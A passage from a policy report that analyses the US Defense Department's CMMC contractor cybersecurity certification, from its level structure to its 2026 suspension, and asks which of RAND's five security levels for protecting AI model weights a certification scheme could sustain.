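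Greenberg Traurig also notes that DoD still doesn't count the cost of meeting the 110 NIST requirements. For a company that met them years ago, the official estimates may be fairly close to what it will spend. But small firms were still complaining about the cost of CMMC in 2026, long after DoD dropped the custom practices and maturity processes. Many of them are probably paying to meet the NIST requirements, which DoD has assumed in its estimates since 2020 that they had already done.

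## Three levels and four ways of being assessed

Some contractors complain about the cost of CMMC's security measures, and others about the cost of proving that they have them. A scheme's designers decide separately how much to require and how strictly to check. Before 2020, DoD required 110 measures of every company with CUI but rarely checked that they were in place. It could instead have required only antivirus software and sent an inspector to every office to check for it.

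CMMC 1.0 had five levels of requirements. At every level, an outside assessor examined the company and failed it if it missed a single requirement. In CMMC 2.0, DoD cut the number of levels to three and introduced several kinds of assessment.

### Who assesses whom

The table shows the assessment rules as DoD wrote them into law in 2024. It suspended some of them in July 2026.

| New level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
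|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCI | 15 | The company | Every year |
| 2, self-assessed | CUI that isn't defense related | 110 | The company | Every three years |
| 2, certified | Defense-related CUI | 110 | A third-party assessor | Every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 134 | Government assessors | Every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. The program manager chooses the level for each contract, and the winner must have the matching assessment by the time of the award.

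After announcing CMMC 2.0, DoD changed how it decides which Level 2 companies can assess themselves. Under the November 2021 notice, companies working on "prioritized" acquisitions would need a third-party assessor, and those working on other acquisitions would assess themselves every year. The final version instead bases the decision on the type of information involved. GAO explained in March 2026 that a company can't assess itself if its CUI is defense related. Most of the CUI that DoD gives its contractors presumably is, so the change left little room for self-assessment.

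### Did five levels really become three?

By the amount of security required, they did. A company now has 15, 110 or 134 requirements to meet, and nothing in between.

But a company bidding on a contract could face four possible requirements under either version. Under CMMC 1.0, a contract could have required Level 1, 3, 4 or 5, since DoD didn't expect to require Level 2. Under CMMC 2.0, it can require Level 1, Level 2 with a self-assessment, Level 2 with a third-party assessment, or Level 3.

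At the new Levels 2 and 3, a company with a few gaps can get a conditional status while it fixes them. If each conditional status counts separately, there are seven possible results, compared with five certificates under CMMC 1.0, so by that measure DoD made the scheme more complicated.

Four is a fairer count than seven, because a conditional status is temporary and no contract requires one. The four demands in CMMC 2.0 are also easier for companies to manage than the four in CMMC 1.0. Suppose the machine shop from the earlier sections has assessed itself at new Level 2, and its next contract requires a third-party assessor. It has to pay for the assessment, but if its self-assessment was accurate, it doesn't have to change anything on its network. A company moving from old Level 3 to old Level 4 would have had to add 26 practices.

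DoD also has less to maintain. Both kinds of Level 2 assessment use the same 110 requirements, so one set of guidance can serve both companies that assess themselves and professional assessors.

The disadvantage is that "Level 2" now covers both outside assessments and self-assessments. An old Level 3 certificate would have meant that an outside assessor had found every practice in place. A subcontractor that describes itself as Level 2 today may have had an assessor on site for a week, or its owner may have filled in a spreadsheet, so the prime contractor has to ask which kind of assessment it had.

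### Why DoD relaxed the checks

In November 2021, GAO counted only five fully certified assessment organizations, with more than 190 others waiting for DoD's own specialists to inspect them. DoD had planned about 1,500 assessments in the first year of the rollout, rising to about 47,900 a year by the fourth, not counting renewals. With only those five organizations, each would have had to do about 300 assessments in the first year and more than 9,500 in the fourth.

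None of the 11 acquisitions DoD had named as candidates for the first year included the requirement, and no ordinary contractor had been assessed. One commenter on the interim rule worried that the few approved assessors would serve large companies first, leaving small ones unable to compete for contracts while they waited.

Most companies would also probably have failed a strict assessment. Only about 16 percent, and later 22 percent, of the companies that DoD's specialists had assessed met all the NIST requirements. If other contractors with CUI were no better, a strict assessment would have turned away almost four out of five, and DoD can't keep buying weapons if it cuts off most of its suppliers. Even more would have failed old Level 3, because it had additional requirements.

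These percentages don't show how far the companies fell short. A company that met 109 requirements counts as a failure, and so does one that met 30. If many were close, an all-or-nothing rule would have excluded companies only a few weeks' work from passing.

### How many companies would assess themselves

When DoD announced CMMC 2.0, officials expected about half of the roughly 80,000 companies with CUI to assess themselves. That plan didn't last. By the time DoD proposed its rule in December 2023, it expected almost all of them to need an outside assessor:

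| Assessment | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, by the company | 139,201 | 62.9% |
| Level 2, by the company | 4,000 | 1.8% |
| Level 2, by a third-party assessor | 76,598 | 34.6% |
| Level 3, by the government | 1,487 | 0.7% |
| Total | 221,286 | 100% |

In the final rule of October 2024, DoD still projected that only 4,000 of the 80,598 companies at the new Level 2, or about 5 percent, would assess themselves. The round number looks like a guess, but DoD clearly meant self-assessment at Level 2 to be the exception.

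DoD therefore relaxed the checks a great deal for FCI and very little for CUI. Nearly 140,000 companies at Level 1 no longer needed an outside assessor, which removed most of the assessments that CMMC 1.0 would have required. DoD expected 56,689 small firms to need a third-party assessment at the new Level 2, more than the 48,999 it had expected at the old Level 3.

This seems like a sensible place to save assessors' time. A company with only FCI holds information like delivery schedules, and the 15 safeguards are simple enough for most owners to check. A company with CUI may hold the drawings for a missile part, and it has to interpret 110 requirements, some of them technical.

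### A conditional pass, with a deadline

DoD also relaxed the all-or-nothing requirement. The 2024 final rule again allows plans of action at the new Levels 2 and 3, within limits.

The limits use the 110-point score that DoD introduced in 2020. Each unmet requirement costs a company five, three or one of its points, depending on how much the gap matters. Because the deductions add up to more than 110, a score can be negative, and the lowest possible is −203. To get a conditional status at new Level 2, a company must satisfy three conditions:

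- Its score is at least 88, which is 80 percent of 110.
- Every gap is worth only one point. The one exception is encryption that the company uses but that lacks the required federal validation, which costs three points.
- None of the gaps is on a short list of requirements that can't wait, such as escorting visitors and keeping a log of who enters the building.

The company then has 180 days to fix all the gaps and pass a second assessment that covers them. If it doesn't, the conditional status expires.

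Here is how the machine shop would do with different gaps, assuming that the one-point gaps are ones the rule lets it postpone:

| What the shop hasn't done | Score | Share of 110 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 110 | 100% | Final status |
| 12 one-point requirements | 98 | 89% | Conditional status |
| 22 one-point requirements | 88 | 80% | Conditional status |
| 23 one-point requirements | 87 | 79% | No status |
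| Multifactor authentication | 105 | 95% | No status |

The one-point requirements include limiting failed login attempts, locking idle screens and stopping people from reusing old passwords. A company that hasn't met 22 of them can win the contract and start work, but one that lacks only multifactor authentication can't, even though its score is 17 points higher. This is reasonable because, without multifactor authentication, a stolen password could be enough to let an attacker into the company's network.

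CMMC 2.0 is stricter than the older clause and more forgiving than CMMC 1.0. Four of these five shops would have failed under CMMC 1.0 and been treated alike. The older clause would have allowed all five to receive the drawings and given the four with gaps as long as they liked to fix them. A conditional status involves some risk, because an attacker can do a lot in 180 days. But a company with a deadline and a contract to lose is much more likely to finish the work than one that has only made a promise.

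The new Level 3 has similar rules. A company must meet at least 20 of the 24 additional requirements, then meet the rest within 180 days. It can't postpone the most important ones, such as the security operations center. Level 1 has no conditional status because its 15 safeguards are so basic that a company must meet all of them.

The conditional status would raise the pass rate above the 22 percent that DoD's specialists found. GAO's figures don't include the companies' scores, so they can't be used to calculate the increase.

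### Waivers

DoD can also waive the assessment altogether. A January 2025 memo gave senior acquisition officials the power to approve waivers and set out a process.

A waiver lifts all or part of the assessment requirement. The CUI clause still applies, so the company must still protect the information. A waiver could be useful if, say, the only maker of a valve can't find an assessor before the Navy needs the valve.

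Waivers would not help with a shortage of assessors on some of DoD's more sensitive work, though. The memo states that a waiver would not be appropriate when the work has to go to contractors with security clearances. GAO pointed out that those companies' subcontractors would need their certificates even if there weren't enough assessors.

GAO also warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program's purpose of verifying compliance. Companies that expect a waiver have less reason to pay for an assessment, and those that have already paid will feel cheated when a competitor gets the same contract without one.

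### Were there enough assessors?

By December 2025, there were 92 authorized assessment organizations, up from five. Another 14 had passed their own inspection and were waiting for authorization, and 14 more were waiting for inspection. The organizations could draw on 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom were qualified to lead a team. Even with this growth, DoD's projection called for far more work.

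If 76,598 companies each need a certificate every three years, assessors must complete about 25,500 assessments a year. That is about 280 for each of the 92 organizations, or more than one every working day. DoD's cost estimate assumed 120 hours of assessors' time for a small firm. At that rate, the assessments would require about 1,500 full-time assessors, and larger companies would probably take longer.

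The gap may be a little smaller than it looks. There were also 1,339 certified professionals, who can work on an assessment if a certified assessor makes the final decisions, and demand would have built up gradually as new contracts came along. But few assessors do only CMMC assessments all year, and companies facing the same deadline would want theirs at the same time.

Experts interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said DoD needed thousands of third-party assessors instead of around 100. If they meant organizations, that seems too high, because 2,000 organizations would each have only about 13 assessments a year, which wouldn't keep many of them in business. If they meant people, they were probably about right.

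In March 2026, GAO found that DoD had not assessed and documented how it would deal with the risk of having too few assessors. GAO did not conclude that there was a shortage. This was the only weak point among the seven elements of planning that GAO examined.

DoD has made the shortage harder to solve by changing its mind about the requirement. People train as assessors, and organizations pay for their own inspections, because they expect customers. But DoD withdrew the requirement in November 2021, when more than 190 organizations were in the queue, and withdrew most of it again in July 2026. Anyone thinking of entering the business now has to consider the risk of a third withdrawal.

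DoD also had a shortage of trained people. Program managers have to choose the right level for each contract, and contracting officers have to write it into the contract. The program office thought 70 percent of the relevant staff, about 113,000 people, should take the introductory course within a year of the program's start. By September 2025, two months before the start, 267 had finished it.

### Eight months of the easiest phase

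CMMC 2.0 became law in December 2024, and DoD began putting it into contracts on 10 November 2025. It planned to add the stricter checks one at a time, on a schedule set out in CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, and in GAO's and DoD's own accounts:

- Phase I, November 2025: self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2
- Phase II, November 2026: third-party assessments at Level 2
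- Phase III, November 2027: government assessments at Level 3
- Phase IV, November 2028: CMMC in all contracts that it covers

DoD had reached only Phase I when its Chief Information Officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended Phase II and all later phases on 13 July 2026. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, Under Secretary Michael Duffey told officials in a companion memo to remove third-party and government assessments from solicitations and contracts. They had to amend solicitations "as soon as practicable", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). For existing contracts, they could wait for the next routine modification but had to make the change before exercising another option. The instruction suggests that some program managers had started to require outside assessments ahead of schedule.

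Some companies already had certificates by then, though GAO's March report gives no count for Level 2 or Level 3. An October survey by Redspin, which carries out CMMC assessments, found that most respondents had Level 2 certification or were working toward it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. People who answer an assessment company's survey are probably more interested in certification than most. Companies had little reason to hurry toward Level 3, since the requirement was more than a year away.

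No one can tell whether three levels have worked better than five. DoD tested the original scheme only in simulated assessments of one contractor and its subcontractors, which began in April 2020. The new scheme ran for eight months, mostly with companies assessing themselves. GAO reports that DoD has since acted on GAO's 2021 advice to develop measures of outcomes, but these could cover only the three-level scheme, and there are no outcome data from the five-level scheme for comparison.

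CMMC 2.0 appeared in contracts, which CMMC 1.0 never did. The simpler requirements surely helped, but so did starting with self-assessments, which don't need outside assessors.

### DoD kept the requirement and dropped the check

The July 2026 suspension works like a waiver for everybody. The requirements still apply, but DoD now enforces them only through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments", according to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

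DoD gave two main reasons. Davies said there were too few assessors to do all the evaluations in time for November, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). Davies also said CMMC's costs were driving small businesses away from defense work. The suspension memo called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the industrial base quickly.

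The shortage of assessors is a good reason to delay Phase II, but not to remove outside assessments from contracts that already required them, at least where the company had found an assessor or already had its certificate.

The cost argument for the suspension depends on which costs companies can't afford, and the answers DoD collected in July support it only weakly. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal DoD summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industrial base. Respondents frequently mentioned software licenses, specialized systems, documentation, and not knowing which information they had to protect, and some also mentioned assessors' fees.

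Apart from the fees, and perhaps some of the documentation, these are costs of meeting the requirements. A shop that needs an expensive license to store CUI properly needs it whether or not an assessor comes. The suspension saves the shop only the cost of the outside assessment, unless it plans to ignore the requirement. It would then save a great deal, but DoD created CMMC to prevent contractors from doing that.

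The task force reviewing the program has discussed making guidance for assessors more consistent, marking CUI more clearly, adjusting the deadlines for fixing some gaps, and restarting Phase II in a narrower form. DoD had approved none of these changes by the end of October. It had also asked companies which of the 110 NIST requirements meaningfully reduce risk, so it may shorten that list too.

Clearer marking seems the most promising of these. If a company can't tell which files are CUI, it has to protect its whole network or guess. Clearer marking would let it keep CUI on a small part of the network, which would lower the cost of both the safeguards and the assessment without weakening either.

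### Has the original problem come back?

Critics of the suspension think DoD is returning to the system that failed before 2019. Self-assessments have a role but aren't the same as independent checks, according to George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026). Arrington, a former DoD chief information officer, wrote in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was no time to loosen the standard. DoD has technically loosened only the check. But the 2019 audit found elementary gaps at companies that were supposed to be following the same standard, so the standard may have little effect without a check.

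The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told DoD that its private, market-based approach was "the converse of bureaucracy". The Cyber AB depends on that approach for its existence, so its support is unsurprising. Third-party assessment has its own weakness because companies choose and pay their assessors. An assessor who fails too many clients may lose new business to other assessors.

Self-assessment in 2026 is at least stricter than self-attestation was in 2017. A company has to report a score to DoD, fix any remaining gaps by a deadline, and affirm every year that it still complies.

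The main reply to the critics is that companies that lie risk serious legal liability. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims to get government money can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) argues that the suspension may increase this risk, because companies' own statements will face more scrutiny when there is no outside assessment. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* mentions two recent settlements, of $4.6 million by MORSE Corp and $875,000 by Georgia Tech Research Corporation. In such cases, the company is liable for the false statement even if nothing was stolen.

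The MORSE case shows how far off a self-assessment can be. According to the Justice Department, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. The company didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

So the threat of liability is real, and $4.6 million is many times the cost of an assessment. But MORSE learned its true score from an outside consultant, and DoD no longer requires an outside assessment. Without the consultant, MORSE might have kept believing that its score was 104, or could more easily have claimed to believe it.

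Liability also doesn't address honest mistakes. The law covers false statements that a company makes knowingly or recklessly. An owner who reads a requirement carefully but misunderstands it isn't liable under it, yet the drawings are just as exposed. The trade-group surveys that DoD cited in 2020 suggest that many contractors didn't know the rules well.

The government's own checks are also unlikely to catch many dishonest companies. In 2020, DoD planned roughly 310 assessments a year, a rate at which the average company with CUI could expect a visit once every 260 years. Employees who report their employers are probably a bigger threat to a dishonest company.

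DoD could get much more out of those 310 visits by choosing the companies at random. A random sample of that size would show, to within five or six percentage points, what share of self-assessed companies meet the requirements. It would also show how far companies' reported scores differ from those DoD's specialists give them. If the scores were usually close, DoD could let most companies assess themselves, but if the gaps were usually similar to MORSE's, it would have a strong case for restarting Phase II.

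## How many levels could a security scheme for AI model weights sustain?

A spy can steal an AI model by taking little more than its weights, the numbers set during training, whereas stealing a weapon's design may require taking files from dozens of contractors.

RAND (2024) focused on the weights because they contain the results of almost everything a developer spends on a model, including computing power, data and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs. To run the stolen model, the thief must also know its architecture (how its parts fit together), but may be able to work that out from the weights. After that, the main expense is computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

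Theft also gets around most safety measures. A developer that offers a model online can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Someone who has the weights can remove most safeguards, as Google DeepMind (2025) pointed out when it added security recommendations to its safety policy, and the developer can't recall the stolen copy. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

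### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and had experts rate how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It generally assigned each security measure to the lowest level at which the attacker had a realistic chance of succeeding at the attack it prevents. As in CMMC, each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

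| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, insiders | Restricted access to weights, insider threat program | 2 |
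| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, formally verified hardware | 8 |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 attacker's operation to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

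RAND treats its classes of attacker as points along a continuum, so it could have chosen four or seven classes. The natural break with the best evidence is between SL3 and SL4, because eight of the 38 attacks are probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A developer that worries only about criminals can therefore ignore those eight.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It lists 44 kinds of attack and again proposes five cumulative levels of protection against them.

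The 2024 levels also borrow from CMMC. RAND's SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171 and, as a future step, those in CMMC 2.0 Level 3. DoD's highest level is therefore only part of RAND's middle one, even though DoD wrote it with state attackers in mind and SL3 is for criminals and insiders. This is because DoD aimed only to reduce the risk from state attackers, whereas a system at a RAND level should probably stop the attackers it is meant for.

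### How developers and governments use the levels

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by a research organization that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies on severe risks. These policies typically name dangerous capabilities and the protections a developer intends to have in place when a model acquires those capabilities. Some use RAND's levels, but rarely without changes.

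In April 2026, Google raised its standard for misuse risks to a level of its own, "Security Level 2+", according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack. The new level is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it applies to three kinds of capability: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

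At the other extreme, Google's September 2025 AI safety framework reserved its highest protection, Security Level 4, for models that could fully automate the work of any of the company's AI research teams, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't strictly require these levels. The company can accept the security of a model's weights if it reaches the recommended level or if the company "otherwise" judges it adequate. One possible reason for that judgment is that the security matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, they could all stay below the recommended level.

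Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Anthropic promises less in its own plan for the novel weapons threshold, which is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones, called ASL-3. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic now argues some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. As of early December, the July 2026 version of the policy was the newest that Anthropic listed.

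ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards despite their similar names. RAND included insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, but Anthropic has excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard since May 2025. Comparing Google's 2+, Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 requires reading their definitions.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical, and lists its own security controls without using RAND's levels.

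Governments have been vaguer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Drafts of the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, made RAND's SL3 the minimum. The final version of July 2025 dropped the label and lets each developer set its own security goal, but the goal must cover at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to SL3 in substance. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't name a level either.

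SL5 is mostly a target for planning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project that brings together AI companies, data center operators, chip providers and national security officials to write a standard for it. Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft in March 2026. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort with the same goal.

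### Four conditions for a level worth certifying

CMMC's history suggests four conditions that a level should meet before anyone issues certificates for it. These conditions are this report's inference, and neither DoD nor RAND lists them.

1. **Some decision depends on the level.** DoD expected no contract to require old Level 2.
2. **Its requirements differ in substance from the next level's.** DoD gave old Levels 4 and 5 the same purpose, which left officials with no test for choosing between them.
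3. **Someone maintains a text that defines it.** DoD would have had to keep its custom practices up to date by itself, but NIST maintains the standards that replaced them.
4. **Assessors can tell it from its neighbors.** Under CMMC 1.0, one incomplete plan could cost a company a level, even though assessors might have disagreed about the evidence.

A scheme can check some companies more closely without adding a level, as CMMC does with the two kinds of assessment at its new Level 2.

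The four conditions come from a single scheme, and DoD never used its five-level version in a contract, so they could easily be too strict. Other security schemes have lasted for decades, including one with seven levels.

### Schemes with three, four and seven levels

| Scheme | What it certifies | Levels | What separates the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Cloud services for US agencies | 3 | How much harm a breach could do |
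| FIPS 140 | Encryption hardware and software | 4 | Mainly resistance to tampering |
| Common Criteria | Computer products of many kinds | 7 | How deeply evaluators examine the product |

FedRAMP's three traditional levels, Low, Moderate and High, fit the conditions well. An agency judges how much damage a breach would cause, and that judgment determines which level a cloud service needs. In the current edition of the traditional requirements, the levels have 156, 323 and 410 controls, all drawn from NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls for federal systems. Most authorized services have been at Moderate, but agencies still need Low and High for data that is much less or much more sensitive.

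FIPS 140 also fits, except perhaps at the top. A Level 1 product can be ordinary software. A Level 2 product must show signs of tampering, such as a broken seal, and a Level 3 device must erase its keys when someone opens it. Level 4 adds protection against attacks such as those using extreme temperatures and voltages. Laboratories can test these requirements directly. Buyers ask for particular levels, and Thiergart and colleagues, for example, require at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between SL5 facilities. Few products reach Level 4 and few buyers need it, but keeping it takes little extra work because NIST and the laboratories have to maintain the standard anyway.

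Common Criteria, an international standard, has had seven levels since the 1990s. At the lowest level, EAL1, evaluators mainly test whether the product works as described. At the highest, EAL7, they also need a mathematical proof about its design. If a scheme could keep only the levels that buyers use, most of the seven should have disappeared long ago.

The certificates cluster at a few levels. Many ordinary products are certified at EAL2 or EAL4, often with a few extra requirements. The chips in bank cards and passports usually reach EAL5 or EAL6 because their buyers demand strong evidence. Only a handful of products have reached EAL7, including data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction.

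Governments have also come to rely on fewer levels. The US program stopped relying on levels and now checks each product against a list of requirements for its type. Under a 2014 agreement, countries normally accept each other's certificates only up to EAL2, with exceptions for some jointly written lists of requirements. The EU's newer scheme, which uses the same standard, groups its certificates into two levels, "substantial" and "high".

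So Common Criteria counts against the conditions as a rule about which levels can stay in a written standard. An unused level can stay for decades because leaving it there takes almost no effort. The conditions do better at predicting which levels people will use. The seven levels also measure how closely someone has checked a product, and a product with few security features can still get a high level. They resemble CMMC's choice between self-assessment and outside assessment more than they resemble RAND's levels, so they are weak evidence that buyers could use seven levels of protection.

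### The conditions applied to SL1 to SL5

| Level | Does a decision depend on it? | Does it differ in substance from the next level? | Is there a maintained text? | Could assessors recognize it? | Worth certifying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | No | Only partly, since SL2 is mostly more thorough basics | No | Yes | No |
| SL2 | Indirectly, through Google's 2+ | Yes, SL3 adds insiders | No, but much of it is standard practice | Yes | Probably not |
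| SL3 | Nearly, since the EU code asks for similar protection | Yes, SL4 adds attacks that only states can carry out | In part, from NIST | Mostly | Yes |
| SL4 | In part, through Anthropic's and Google's recommendations | In principle, but experts disagree | No | Not reliably | Not yet |
| SL5 | Not yet | There is no higher level | An incomplete draft | Not yet | Not yet |

SL1 fails for the same reason as old Level 2. It consists of measures such as strong passwords and screen locks, and RAND considers it sufficient against only the most trivial attackers. A regulator would learn almost nothing from an SL1 certificate about a developer whose models are worth stealing.

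It is less clear whether a scheme could sustain SL2. Security experts broadly agreed on its contents, so assessors would probably agree on them too. But its threat model leaves out insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Google added 2+, evidently because it thought SL2 was too weak for dangerous models.

Unlike old Level 2, which was a transition level, 2+ affects a decision, because Google uses it to decide how well to protect certain models. But it covers insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states, which is almost the same list as SL3's. If Google's measures would stop those attackers, 2+ should be SL3. If they only make an attack harder, an assessor would need a text that explains how much harder. A certification scheme should have one level for these attackers, and its writers should decide which kinds of insider it covers.

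SL3 is the best candidate. The EU code nearly requires it, and two of the texts SL3 draws on already exist, with assessors trained for one of them. Some of RAND's experts wanted the level slightly higher, some wanted it slightly lower, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures, but a standards committee can settle disagreements of that kind.

### Could an assessor use a text for SL4 or SL5?

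RAND's experts disagreed far more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If both groups became assessors, whether a data center passed might depend on which group inspected it.

Some of the measures are easier to check than others. An assessor can confirm that a developer bans unauthorized devices from a room, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer has made a "significant investment in advanced security systems" or whether its team has enough experience with intelligence agencies. RAND gives more detail in an appendix, but it describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It wrote them to inform security teams, so their vagueness is a problem only if somebody uses them to assess compliance.

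A limit on output is one example of a requirement that could be tested. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and the machines holding them can send out at most one megabyte per second. A thief using the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy the weights. At 10 kilobytes per second, the theft would take more than six years. An assessor could measure the limit and do the same calculation.

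The limit also affects legitimate users. At about four bytes of text per token, 10 kilobytes per second is 2,500 tokens per second, enough for perhaps 50 people reading answers at 50 tokens per second each. That might suit a small research team but not a public service with millions of users. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The right figure depends on the model's size and what the developer does with it, so a standard might have to set a minimum time for copying the weights instead of a maximum speed.

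Other SL4 measures depend on products that aren't ready, so an assessor can't fail developers for lacking them. Confidential computing, for instance, protects data while a chip is working on it, even from other software on the same machine. RAND's experts strongly favored it but considered it immature in mid-2024. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. For instance, the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the computer's main processor, and chipmakers generally don't claim to protect against physical attacks.

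SL5 now has more of a standard than SL4. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, meaning that it adds to or adapts existing controls. DoD built the new Level 3 from NIST requirements in a similar way. The draft describes how a developer would keep its weights in enclaves, which are small isolated zones inside a network with no outside connection. Only approved and cryptographically signed code could run there, and each enclave would have to sit in a single building.

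But the draft is only version 0.1. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialized hardware, and leaves most of the other necessary controls to later editions. It also lists open questions that are central to the level, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data. The draft requires developers to screen outside data, but nobody yet knows whether screening would stop a state, so an assessor could confirm only that it takes place.

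The boundary between SL4 and SL5 is also blurred in practice. At its threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic wants developers to show that theft won't make even groups backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It suggests security roughly in line with SL4, but RAND designed SL4 to stop most standard state operations, not the top-priority ones. A model that could automate AI research would surely be a top priority for some states. Either Anthropic expects governments to restrain the most dangerous attackers in some other way, or SL4 isn't enough to meet that goal. Anthropic's policy partly supports the first reading, because it would not require protection against states that have joined a credible safety regime.

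### Where the comparison with CMMC breaks down

The conditions come from a scheme for some 200,000 companies, whereas METR lists only about a dozen AI developers that have published frontier safety policies. With so few developers, a rarely used level could be more practical to run. CMMC needed far more outside assessments than its assessors could handle, but DoD's own specialists planned to do 110 or so in-depth assessments each year, about nine times the number of developers on METR's list. Although weight security would take much longer to assess than a contractor's network, one government team could probably visit every major developer each year.

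Developers can also afford more than a machine shop can. DoD's estimate of $21.1 million for setup at the new Level 3 is about a tenth of what Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train. SL4 and SL5 would cost far more, since they could require new buildings and make researchers less productive. Still, the cost of an assessment is unlikely to drive a leading developer out of business.

With so few companies, assessors could rely less on a checklist. A team could spend months studying one developer's systems and then try to steal the weights, as RAND recommends at SL4. Detailed written requirements would then matter less, because a successful theft is good evidence that security failed, whatever the requirements are. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the weights are secure, since the testers wouldn't have a state's budget or its stock of secret software flaws.

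But if only three developers needed SL5, nobody would build a business on certifying them, and any private assessor would depend heavily on each client. Anthropic recognizes a similar danger in the outside reviews of its risk reports, and wants to avoid reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. Government assessors, which DoD chose for the new Level 3, would avoid that dependence and would know more about how states attack.

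The schemes also assign levels differently. DoD mostly goes by the kind of information a contractor holds, which an official can usually determine by looking at a document. RAND goes by the attacker, and a developer can't tell from its weights who will try to steal them. Developers instead test what the model can do. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, they infer who would want it and how much protection it needs. Each step adds uncertainty, so developers may be choosing a precisely defined security level based on a rough guess.

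Capabilities don't fall into five groups either. Anthropic noted in 2025 that its thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be dangerous in biology but not in AI research, for example. A scheme can still cover many dangers with few security levels, because developers can assign several thresholds to the same level. Google uses level 2+ for three kinds of misuse, and Anthropic recommends SL4 at two very different thresholds.

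Attackers also improve, which is a more serious problem for weights than for CMMC. A drawing that is CUI today will probably still be CUI in three years, so DoD can leave it at the same level, but a list of measures that stops criminals today may not stop them by then. Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more dangerous. The list for SL3 might then have to include measures that RAND put in SL4. A certificate for weight security should therefore name the edition of the standard and expire in well under three years.

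Finally, DoD could borrow its highest level from NIST, but AI developers have no equivalent to borrow. FedRAMP High and the rules for top-secret facilities cover parts of SL4 and SL5, but they weren't written for a model that must answer millions of users while its weights stay secret. Somebody has to write new requirements, despite CMMC's trouble with custom practices, because the alternative at these levels may be no standard at all. That trouble is a reason to start from NIST's catalog and add only what is missing, as Thiergart and colleagues have done.

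### Five levels for planning, fewer for certificates

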